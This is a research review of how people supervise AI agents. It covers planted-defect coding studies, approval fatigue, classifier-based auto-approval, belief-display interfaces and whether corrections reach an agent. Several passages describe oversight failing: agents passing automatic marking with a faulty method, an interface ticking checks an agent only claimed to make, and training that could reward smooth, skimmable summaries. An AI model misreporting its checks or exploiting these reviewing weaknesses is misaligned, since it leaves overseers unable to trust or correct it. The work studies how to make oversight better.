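Code allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant got two correct programs, two with a silent defect and two with a visible one. Participants could move on only after the code passed a set of automatic checks. The visible defects failed these checks, and a comment explained the problem. The silent defects passed them, though the instructions warned that passing did not guarantee correct code.

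Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible defects but give no rate. A rate would mean little, because nobody could proceed until the checks passed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people do without a warning than of how much a warning helps.

After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

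Very few of them had simply waved the code through. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and nor would testing a cancelled charge. But a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, and anyone who tried that would see that it didn't. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks:

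| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects less directly. The largest drop-off was between tasks where people checked something and tasks where they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without naming anything to look for. In five others, they misread a result on the screen that revealed the problem. Most of these people would have seemed diligent if judged by their number of clicks, tests or messages.

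The 39% is an average over very different defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. Success also rose with skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference.

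People who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent making the repair. They also spent a larger share of the task not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think, though the logs don't record what anyone was thinking.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they targeted their checks better and understood the results. Their confidence barely changed. A visible defect may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. It would fit the complacency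 that Parasuraman and colleagues found in the flight simulation.

### How developers and scientists check agents at work

Laboratory participants know that someone is studying them, and may suspect a trap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

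The developers found it slow to review code they hadn't written, and each time they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again. So they took shortcuts. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful proxy for its work. A developer explained that he looked at the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and did not care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading, and it works if the agent follows its plan and carries out each step properly. The people who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI because the steps looked sensible made much the same assumption.

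Another shortcut was to treat code as correct once it passed its tests, but code with a silent defect can pass them too. Developers also skimmed the agent's explanations, or trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

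Developers did not apply these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Their interviews, from July and August 2025, cannot show how many errors developers missed, and developers who now give agents longer tasks may work differently.

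An agent can reach a correct result by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group, which would have given a wrong answer if that fly had been unusual. The fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic marking. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had arrived at the number.

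Checking an agent's method can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. They recommend showing supervisors a few cues that would reveal an important failure, and give an example from the same laboratory. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a researcher plots the position of both. If the two lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the agent started classifying steps. The plot is made from the tracking data, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. But the plot can miss errors. If the agent confuses two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from zero and one that numbers them from one, every label is one frame off and the plot still looks normal.

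Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and has some control over it. They say product designers tend to provide a pause button and neglect the rest, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for prompts about single commands. Both attribute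 their figures to data from Anthropic.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking what they approve. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and she refuses 30. She may have refused all 10 harmful commands and 20 harmless ones, or 30 harmless ones and no harmful ones. Her approval rate is 97% either way. To tell whether she was careful, we would need to know which commands she should have refused.

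Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The company's summary, reproduced in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes a move from reviewing each action (a gate, in the first section's terms) to letting the agent run and stepping in when needed (a switch).

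This could be a sensible use of limited attention, since a person who no longer clicks through harmless prompts may have more of it left for the moments that matter. But the figures do not show whether the interruptions came at those moments or stopped any errors. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the average newcomer from the start. Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

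Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier screens the agent's actions in place of most prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that this matched or outperformed human approval in internal attacks, outside penetration tests and an analysis of real sessions. That is Anthropic's claim about its own product. The comparison is also with developers clicking through prompts as they normally do, so the classifier could still do worse than an attentive person.

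### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires, or, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". A long run of routine approvals can quickly encourage snap judgements and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Seeing the agent's answer first also makes people less likely to reach a different one. Over months or years, people who hand over their work lose the skill to judge it, much as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

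Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that training could create without any developer intending it. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

This position paper assembles other people's findings, some of which are only distantly related to supervising agents. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper describes the training loop as a potential one. Samir Passi is an author of this paper, the developer interviews and the Data & Society report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

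Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of several systems, including Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with human involvement than alone. In Collaborative Gym, a test environment where a person and an agent share a task, working together improved performance with both real and simulated users, although communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

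These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can help an agent without catching any of its errors. The aquarium visitor can tell the agent whether she lives in Washington State, which it doesn't know. That makes the answer more likely to be right, even if she would never have noticed an invented ticket price. A higher success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well she checks the agent's work, and even weaker evidence of whether she will check it as well next year.

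Mitchell's claim is about change over time, which experiments lasting about an hour can barely test. The hints from them are mixed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved during the session once they had seen their results, and those who often used agents caught about as many defects as the rest. But better programmers caught more, so losing programming skill would probably lead people to miss more defects. The experiment did not test whether using agents causes that loss.

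Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action partway through a plan she has to keep track of. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are needed but doubt that they will be enough, because the supervisor who has to interpret them may be tired or lack practice. The redesigned Magentic-UI gives this doubt some support, since its users had better tools but apparently caught no more errors.

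They propose changing the supervisor's working conditions as well as her screen. She could write down her own judgement before seeing the agent's, take turns with colleagues, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Her employer could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether she catches them. Repeating this test over months would measure how often she catches errors, which can't be inferred from her approval rate or her confidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge her performance.

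## How can an interface show what an agent believes?

An interface can display a belief only if it exists in a readable form. Designers have built agents out of explicit beliefs, attached components that answer questions, and trained agents to write down a belief before each action or to produce a sentence alongside the action. Any of these methods could show a supervisor a belief such as "no logins in 90 days." She also needs to know whether the agent's action depends on that belief, because she can treat a false belief as a warning about the action only if it does.

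### Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs as statements, desires as goals, and intentions as the plans it has committed to. Each plan can have a condition, and the agent chooses the plan only if it believes the condition holds, so the action depends on the belief by design.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent begins by fetching its own staff card. If somebody asks why, the program looks up the goal behind that action, the conditions that held or failed, and the agent's preferences among the available options. This gives six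 factors:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. A contrastive explanation answers that question by giving only the factors that bear on the choice. If somebody asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation says only that the agent has its own card and prefers using it. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. As full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation hardly got longer.

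But the short answer omits the belief that Ann is out. If Ann is at her desk, the agent has passed up better free coffee, and a supervisor who asked only about the cards won't find out. A contrastive answer helps a supervisor find a mistake only if the mistake affects the comparison she thought to ask about.

Winikoff also ran an online study and analysed 104 responses, after excluding 57 for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They saw a full explanation of the system's action, a contrastive one, or none. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

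When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects tossing wasn't the alternative people had in mind.

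Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff speculates that the explanations were too long or complex. Because the systems were trustworthy, the lower confidence was a mistake, and the study can't show whether people would find an agent's false belief.

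### Beliefs that answer questions

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous vehicles in remote places such as the deep sea. In one example, an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two reasons, each with "medium confidence": the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

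A human expert supplied these reasons by watching videos of missions and explaining aloud what the vehicle was doing. The researchers turned the explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, the program compares the tree with the mission's status and history, estimates the probability of each possible reason, and fills in a sentence template. It labels a reason "high confidence" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80%, and "low" below 40%.

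The tree is separate from the software that steers the vehicle, so rewriting the tree would change MIRIAM's answers but not the vehicle's route. "Medium confidence" is MIRIAM's estimate of how likely a reason is, and the vehicle may not be uncertain. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues see the separation as an advantage because it lets the method work with any kind of control software, including neural networks. But if an update changed how the vehicle made decisions, MIRIAM would keep giving the expert's old reasons until somebody revised the tree.

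They left a user evaluation for later. Informal feedback suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce people's confidence in the reporting system, and so might not suit high-risk work.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent itself a belief it can query. A world model is a component that tracks an agent's surroundings and predicts what its actions would do. Agents usually query one by proposing an action, such as changing lanes, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this can hide uncertainty about the present. If a car can't see its blind spot, the world model might predict several futures in which the lane is clear, and the car might then pull out into another vehicle. It would do better to query what is in the blind spot now, find that this is unknown, and look. Their world model supports such queries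 without a hypothetical action.

They tested the idea in text games, including one in which an agent does household chores. When the agent asks where an egg is, the world model lists the possible places with their probabilities. If the agent searches a place and finds no egg, the world model sets that probability to zero and rescales the others:

new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − old probability of the searched place)

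Suppose an agent is looking for an object, and its world model gives a probability of 0.5 that the object is in the fridge, 0.3 that it is on the worktop and 0.2 that it is in the bin. If the agent doesn't find it in the fridge, the probability for the worktop rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and for the bin to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. A supervisor who saw the updated probabilities would know where the agent might look next and what it had ruled out.

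Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in three games. Agents did better when they could query the belief and also check whether a proposed action was valid. To see whether the benefit came only from remembering what the agent had already seen, the researchers tested a version that replied "not yet observed" about everything else. Agents with the full belief consistently did better than agents with this version. In another test, some hiding places were more likely than others. Agents that saw only a list of possible places eventually did about as well as those that also saw probabilities, but they took more steps.

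These improvements suggest that the answers often changed what the agents did. But an agent can skip the question or ignore the answer, so the belief a supervisor reads from the world model may not be the one the agent acted on.

The researchers also wrote the beliefs by hand, using their knowledge of the games. In one task, an egg was in the bin. An agent without access to the belief searched places such as shelves, where the game never puts eggs, and ran out of moves. An agent with access got a list that left those places out, and found the egg. Some of the benefit therefore came from inside knowledge that a world model for a real office would have to learn. Only language models used the query interface in these tests, though a supervisor could ask the same questions.

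### A belief written before each action

In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a short block of text before every tool call. The block contains a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast, and a decision to "trust" the forecast or "abstain". The agent forecasts whether the command will finish without an error and, if it is about to run a test, whether the test will pass. An agent that abstains still acts, but doesn't commit to the forecast.

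In one example, the agent had to fix a bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Django's address checker accepted web addresses that contained line breaks. By step 7, the agent had written a small script to reproduce the bug and was about to run it.

| Part of the block | What the agent wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The checker already rejects addresses with line breaks | It accepted them |
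| Forecast for the test | Pass | Fail |
| Forecast for the command | Finishes without an error | Finished without an error |
| Decision | Abstain | |

After seeing the result, the agent wrote a new summary at step 8, in which it now stated that Python was stripping out the line breaks before they reached the checker. The agent added an earlier check, ran the script again and got a pass. Its final version also passed every test in the evaluation.

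A supervisor reading along at step 7 would have seen a false statement about the code. The forecast exposed the error, because the script would have passed if the checker had already been rejecting line breaks. A free-form explanation may contain no claim that a test can contradict. But only some steps allow such a check. In the repository examples used for the first stage of training, 13.1% of steps ran a test with a clear pass or fail.

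The summary is the easiest part of the block for a person to read, but it has the least support. In the second stage of training, ANTE adjusts the forecasts to match actual results and rewards good decisions about when to trust them. It doesn't train the summary in this stage, because nothing checks it.

"Trust" may also mean less than a supervisor would assume. In the paper's worked example, trusting a forecast earns 0.05 if it is right and loses 0.0625 if it is wrong, while abstaining costs 0.02. If p is the probability that the forecast is right, trusting pays better than abstaining when:

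- 0.05p − 0.0625(1 − p) > −0.02
- 0.1125p > 0.0425
- p > 0.38

So on these rewards alone, an agent does best to mark a forecast "trust" even when the forecast is probably wrong. A display should put the measured accuracy of forecasts marked "trust" next to that word.

The block comes before the action, and in an optional mode the action explicitly depends on it. When the agent abstains or predicts a failed test, it writes three alternative blocks, each with an action, and the software runs the action with the best forecast. The action at step 7 was chosen this way, and its forecast of "pass" turned out to be false. Choosing actions this way will tend to favour forecasts that are too optimistic, which are the ones a supervisor would see.

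The largest ANTE agent fixed 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. A similarly trained agent without the block fixed 51.0%, and one that wrote only a summary fixed 52.4%. During the second stage of training, the share of correct test forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. Writing and checking forecasts evidently helped train a better agent. But comparing differently trained agents doesn't show whether changing the text at step 7 would have changed the command. Ge and colleagues also didn't test whether the blocks help a person supervise the agent.

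### A sentence generated beside the action

In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control a robot arm that pushes objects around a board. Given a camera image and a long-term goal, the model produces the arm's next movement and a "transparent statement", a short sentence about what the arm will do.

The model learned from recorded demonstrations to reproduce both the demonstrator's movements and the captions describing each stretch of movement. The researchers then scored its sentences by how many words and phrases they shared with the captions, and its movements by how closely they matched the demonstrator's. These scores don't measure whether the model's sentences match its own movements. Word overlap is also a crude measure of meaning, since a sentence scores lower for using "move" where the caption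 has "place".

One of the movement scores, cosine similarity, is 1 when two movements point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The highest average Wulff and colleagues report is 0.16, and several averages are close to zero. In that best case, the sentences scored 0.53 out of 1 for shared words. A person watching the arm could therefore read a reasonable description of what the demonstrator did next while the arm went somewhere else. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the description will match the arm's path.

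The sentence can influence the movement only if the model writes it first. The researchers tried both orders and got slightly more accurate directions with the movement first (0.04 against 0.01), though another measure of error didn't change. In several settings, a model that produced both a sentence and a movement moved more accurately than one that produced only the movement. Learning to describe actions may help a model learn to act, even if no individual sentence guides a movement.

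A robot can also predict yes-or-no conditions, such as "the robot is holding the book", which are more specific than a sentence. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes robot skills that generate movements together with their expected effects, expressed as these conditions. A planner uses the predictions to track progress and to find another plan when something goes wrong. A camera can often show that a prediction was wrong, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the movement depended on it.

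### Which designs have people tested?

| Design | Does the action depend on the belief shown? | Tested with people? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs (Winikoff) | Yes, by construction | Yes, 104 responses analysed | Preference, trust, self-rated understanding, confidence in the system |
| MIRIAM's decision tree (Chiyah Garcia and colleagues) | No | Informal feedback only | No formal measurements |
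| Belief-based world model (Kumar and colleagues) | Only if the agent asks and uses the answer | No | Performance in games |
| Block before each action (Ge and colleagues) | It can, because the agent writes the block first | No | Tasks completed, accuracy of forecasts |
| Transparent statements (Wulff and colleagues) | It can only if the sentence comes first | No | Similarity to captions and demonstrated movements |

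No participants in these studies were asked to find a planted false belief, so the results don't show how often a supervisor would notice one.

### What should the display include?

A supervisor can't read everything an agent believes, and Winikoff's results suggest that a full explanation can be worse than none. Persiani and Hellström's *The Mirror Agent Model* (2022) describes how a robot can choose what to tell an observer. The robot models what the observer thinks it is doing. It then calculates how much announcing each planned action would raise the probability that the observer assigns to its actual plan, and picks the actions that would raise it most.

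In a user study, people saw a map and tried to guess the robot's goal as it announced parts of its plan. They guessed much faster than people who heard the plan in order, either forwards or backwards. The most informative announcements were usually actions that directly achieved the goal, followed by those that best distinguished the robot's beliefs and plan from the alternatives. The method assumes that the observer reasons the same way the robot does, and the study did not test whether people could tell when the robot was making a mistake.

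The supervisor of the office agent knows that it wants to cancel licence A. She needs to see the few beliefs that, if false, would change that decision. Suppose cancelling A saves £4,000 but costs £50,000 if somebody still needs it, because the supplier deletes the users' files immediately. The agent puts the chance that somebody needs it at 5%, so the expected loss is £2,500. That is less than the saving, so the agent goes ahead. If the chance were above 8% (4,000 ÷ 50,000), it should stop. The display should therefore include the agent's belief about who uses A, but it can leave out the supplier's address, which doesn't affect the decision.

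Here is an invented panel for the case in which the agent relied on an outdated staff directory:

| Cancel licence A? | The supplier will delete all users' files immediately |
|---|---|
| Main belief | All 12 people assigned to A have left the company |
| Source | Staff directory, last updated in June. It may list people who changed department as gone |
| Uncertainty | 5% chance that somebody still needs A. The agent should stop above 8% |
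| Looked for and not found | Requests to keep A, in 12 months of support tickets |
| Not checked | Login log for A |

Using the last line, the supervisor can open the login log, find that people use A every day, and block the cancellation. The line about the source explains why the directory's age matters. In the RoboLeader experiment, people who saw both the agent's reason and the age of its information accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw only the reason.

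The agent has to supply its main belief and the 5% estimate, but ordinary software can fill in much of the rest from the record of tool calls. The company could list the sources an agent must check before any cancellation, and the software would show which ones the agent hadn't opened. The requirements-and-assumptions display for Magentic-UI sometimes put a tick beside a check that the agent had only claimed to make. Taking the list of completed checks from the record would avoid that error, though nobody has tested this panel with people.

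"Looked for and not found" also needs some care. In the household game, a search never misses an egg, so the world model is right to reduce the searched place to zero. An office search can miss things. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people use A, and the login log would miss that use a quarter of the time because it omits one sign-in route. If the agent searches the log and finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

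(0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) = 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%

It would be zero with a complete log, so the panel should show what a search covered as well as what it did not find.

A supervisor can also use the record to catch some false descriptions. If the panel gave "no logins in 90 days" as the agent's main belief but the agent had never opened the login log, the supervisor could see that in the record. But if the agent had opened both the log and the directory, the supervisor couldn't tell from the record which of them led it to cancel A.

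## Does a correction reach the agent?

Suppose the supervisor opens the login log and finds 14 people using licence A. The panel lets her edit the agent's main belief, so she changes "licence A has no users" to "licence A has 14 users". Whether the agent still cancels A depends on what the software does with the edited sentence, and researchers have measured this for only a few kinds of system.

### Where the edit goes

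If the sentence is an upstream description, the agent reads the new version before it chooses its next action, so the edit can stop the cancellation. The edit may still fail, because the agent can probably also see the old directory listing, and nothing forces it to rely on her sentence instead.

If the sentence is a side description, editing it changes only the panel. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a network that predicts a disease and a list of findings, such as bone spurs, from the same x-ray. Both predictions come directly from the image, so overwriting a finding doesn't affect the predicted disease. Similarly, editing an activation verbaliser's output doesn't affect the model unless developers turn the edited words back into an activation and insert it into the model.

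An edit to a stored memory can outlast the current task. The agent might retrieve the edited entry next month, when it reviews its licences again. But it might also never look the entry up, or a nightly job that copies the staff directory into memory might overwrite the edit.

Correcting a belief can come too late if the agent has already made a plan based on it. Believing that nobody uses A, the agent may have written "1. Cancel A. 2. Cancel C. 3. Report the savings." The plan doesn't mention users, so if the agent follows the steps without reconsidering them, it will cancel A even after the belief is corrected. Deleting step 1 without correcting the belief saves A for now, but the agent may put the step back when it next makes a plan, so the supervisor should change both the belief and the plan.

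### Uptake, persistence and containment

A correction has uptake when the agent then acts as it would if it held the new belief. A tester can check this with two copies of the agent in a safe environment. She edits one copy to believe that a directory lists 14 users, and gives the other a directory that listed 14 users from the start. If the edit worked, the two copies should behave alike.

If the agent stops the cancellation, that is only weak evidence that it accepted the correction, because any edit might make an agent cautious. An agent that believes A has 14 users should also renew 14 seats and leave A out of its report on savings.

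A correction persists if the agent doesn't return to its old belief at any later step, for example by rereading the directory an hour later and concluding again that A has no users.

Containment means that unrelated behaviour stays the same. The agent should still cancel licence C, which really is unused. But it has good reason to recheck licence B, because the directory that was wrong about A also lists B's users as gone. The tester must therefore decide in advance which behaviour counts as unrelated. A language model's behaviour also varies from run to run, so she needs to know how much two unedited runs differ before she attributes a difference to the edit.

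### Correcting a memory

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tested corrections to a stored memory. Their system asked a language model yes-or-no questions about animals and plants and stored each answer as a sentence with a truth value and a strength, such as "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. A separate constraint solver compared the answers with rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". When answers clashed, the solver flipped some of them to keep the total weight of broken rules and overruled answers as low as it could. For example, the model had answered that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver flipped "vertebrate" to false, because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other beliefs, such as "a pine is a tree".

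The questions came in ten batches. In a brief test, a person corrected every wrong belief in the memory after the first batch, about six on average, and the system then continued as before. Its final accuracy and consistency each rose by two percentage points, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves. Accuracy is F1, which combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that its answers satisfy.

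The corrections therefore had some uptake, since they improved answers to other questions. The two-point gain took only about six edits, though it is small compared with the solver's, which raised F1 from 69% to 86% without human help. Kassner and colleagues call the result preliminary, and the totals don't show whether some answers got worse. In a separate check relevant to containment, reminding the model of random beliefs about other animals and plants before each question did not significantly change the results.

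The solver could also undo a correct belief. The model knew that a rat is not a cat, but the solver flipped this because rats catch mice, have tails and so on, and together these weak hints outweighed the right answer. A supervisor's correction could go the same way. Suppose the memory holds "A has 14 users" at strength 0.9, and also "everyone assigned to A has left" and "nobody has logged in to A since spring", each at 0.5. If the solver can't break the rules that link them, it has two options:

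- Keep the correction and flip both old beliefs: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- Keep both old beliefs and flip the correction: 0.9

The second option costs less, so the solver would restore "no users". A designer could prevent this by locking whatever the supervisor enters.

### Agents that neglect what they see

In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents do household chores in a text game. One agent needs a knife and reads that there is one in front of it, but then writes that it still has to find a knife and goes looking for one. Ignoring observations in this way was a leading cause of failure in the game.

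The researchers collected 100 of these cases and probed what the agents believed. They added a question to the agent's history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the scores that the network gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word. They subtracted the "no" score from the "yes" score. Since some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened, they then subtracted the same difference for the question asked without any history. If the true answer was "no", they reversed the sign, so that a positive result always meant a correct belief. With invented scores and a true answer of "yes":

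- With the history: 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0
- Without the history: 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5
- Belief value: −1.0 − 0.5 = −1.5, a wrong belief

Before the agents acted, the belief values were close to zero. After they acted, but before they saw the result, the values were firmly wrong. Seeing the result improved the values only slightly, and they remained wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. A crowded history doesn't explain it, because 95% of the cases persisted when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns.

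The researchers then added a description of the game's true state to the history. The belief values became positive and the agents' success rates rose markedly, so the agents could use the facts once they had taken them in. This is encouraging for supervisors, since an interface can easily add a plain statement to what an agent reads. But the description may have included more than the one fact the agents had missed. The researchers also probed the belief right after adding the description, so the result is better evidence that the agents took in the correction than that they retained it.

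To check the probe, the researchers compared its answers with the agent's next written thought in 100 cases. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". But both are outputs of the same model, and neither necessarily drove the action. The rise in success is better evidence because it depends on what the agents did.

Wang and colleagues also designed a routine that doesn't need anyone to supply the truth. Before each action, the agent writes what it expected to see, compares this with what it saw, and writes an updated belief. The next step starts from that belief instead of the full history of observations. The table gives success rates without and then with the routine, on tasks that were not in the agents' training.

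| Agent | ALFWorld (chores) | VirtualHome (chores) | ScienceWorld (school experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model trained by trial and reward | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The routine helped most when the model had trained with it. The benefit doesn't seem to come from extra writing, at least for DeepSeek in ALFWorld. When that agent reflected on its work several times instead of using the routine, it wrote more but succeeded less often (46.3%).

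A belief like this would be a good thing for a supervisor to edit, because the agent reads it before acting and builds its next belief on it. For the same reason, a mistake in it could carry over into later beliefs. No supervisor edited the beliefs in these experiments.

### Overwriting a concept

In a language-model agent, a correction has to compete with everything else the agent has read. A concept bottleneck model, the design that Koh and colleagues studied, removes the competition. The first part of the network turns a knee x-ray into values for ten findings that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part computes the severity of the arthritis from those ten values and nothing else:

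x-ray → ten findings → severity

If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that value. The second part of the model then recalculates the severity using only the findings, including her correction.

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist with a program that looked up the true values. Correcting just two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. In a second task, a model identified 200 species of bird from features such as wing colour and beak shape. Corrections improved its accuracy too, but a large gain required several, partly because the program chose which features to correct at random and many were probably irrelevant to the bird.

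The effect of a correction depended on the model's training. One version learned to grade severity from the true findings instead of the model's own guesses. It did better than the other versions when the program corrected all ten findings, and slightly worse when the program corrected none. Another version learned mainly to grade severity, with little pressure to get the findings right. Replacing its findings with the true ones slightly increased its error, because the second part of the network had learned to use the value labeled "bone spur" for something else.

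### How a true correction can do harm

Researchers call the usual cause leakage, meaning that a concept's value contains more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model has a value for bone spurs but none for swelling, which affects the grade. In training, it might learn to output 0.7 for a spur with swelling and 0.9 for a spur alone. A display that rounds both to "bone spur: yes" hides the difference. A radiologist who is certain about the spur changes 0.7 to 1. The second part of the network then treats the knee as if it had no swelling and lowers the grade, even though her correction was accurate.

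*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) describes this mechanism in general terms. The predictor comes to rely on the leaked information, and overwriting the value destroys that information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage has always occurred when a model responds badly to corrections, but it can also be present when the model responds well, so a few successful edits don't rule it out.

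Later researchers disagree about the remedy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the extra information during training, and reports that accuracy then rises steadily with each group of concepts a user corrects. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for keeping it, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters and a model limited to that list loses accuracy. On this view, leakage is harmless as long as the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites. The paper encourages this by training models to predict well after a user has corrected every concept.

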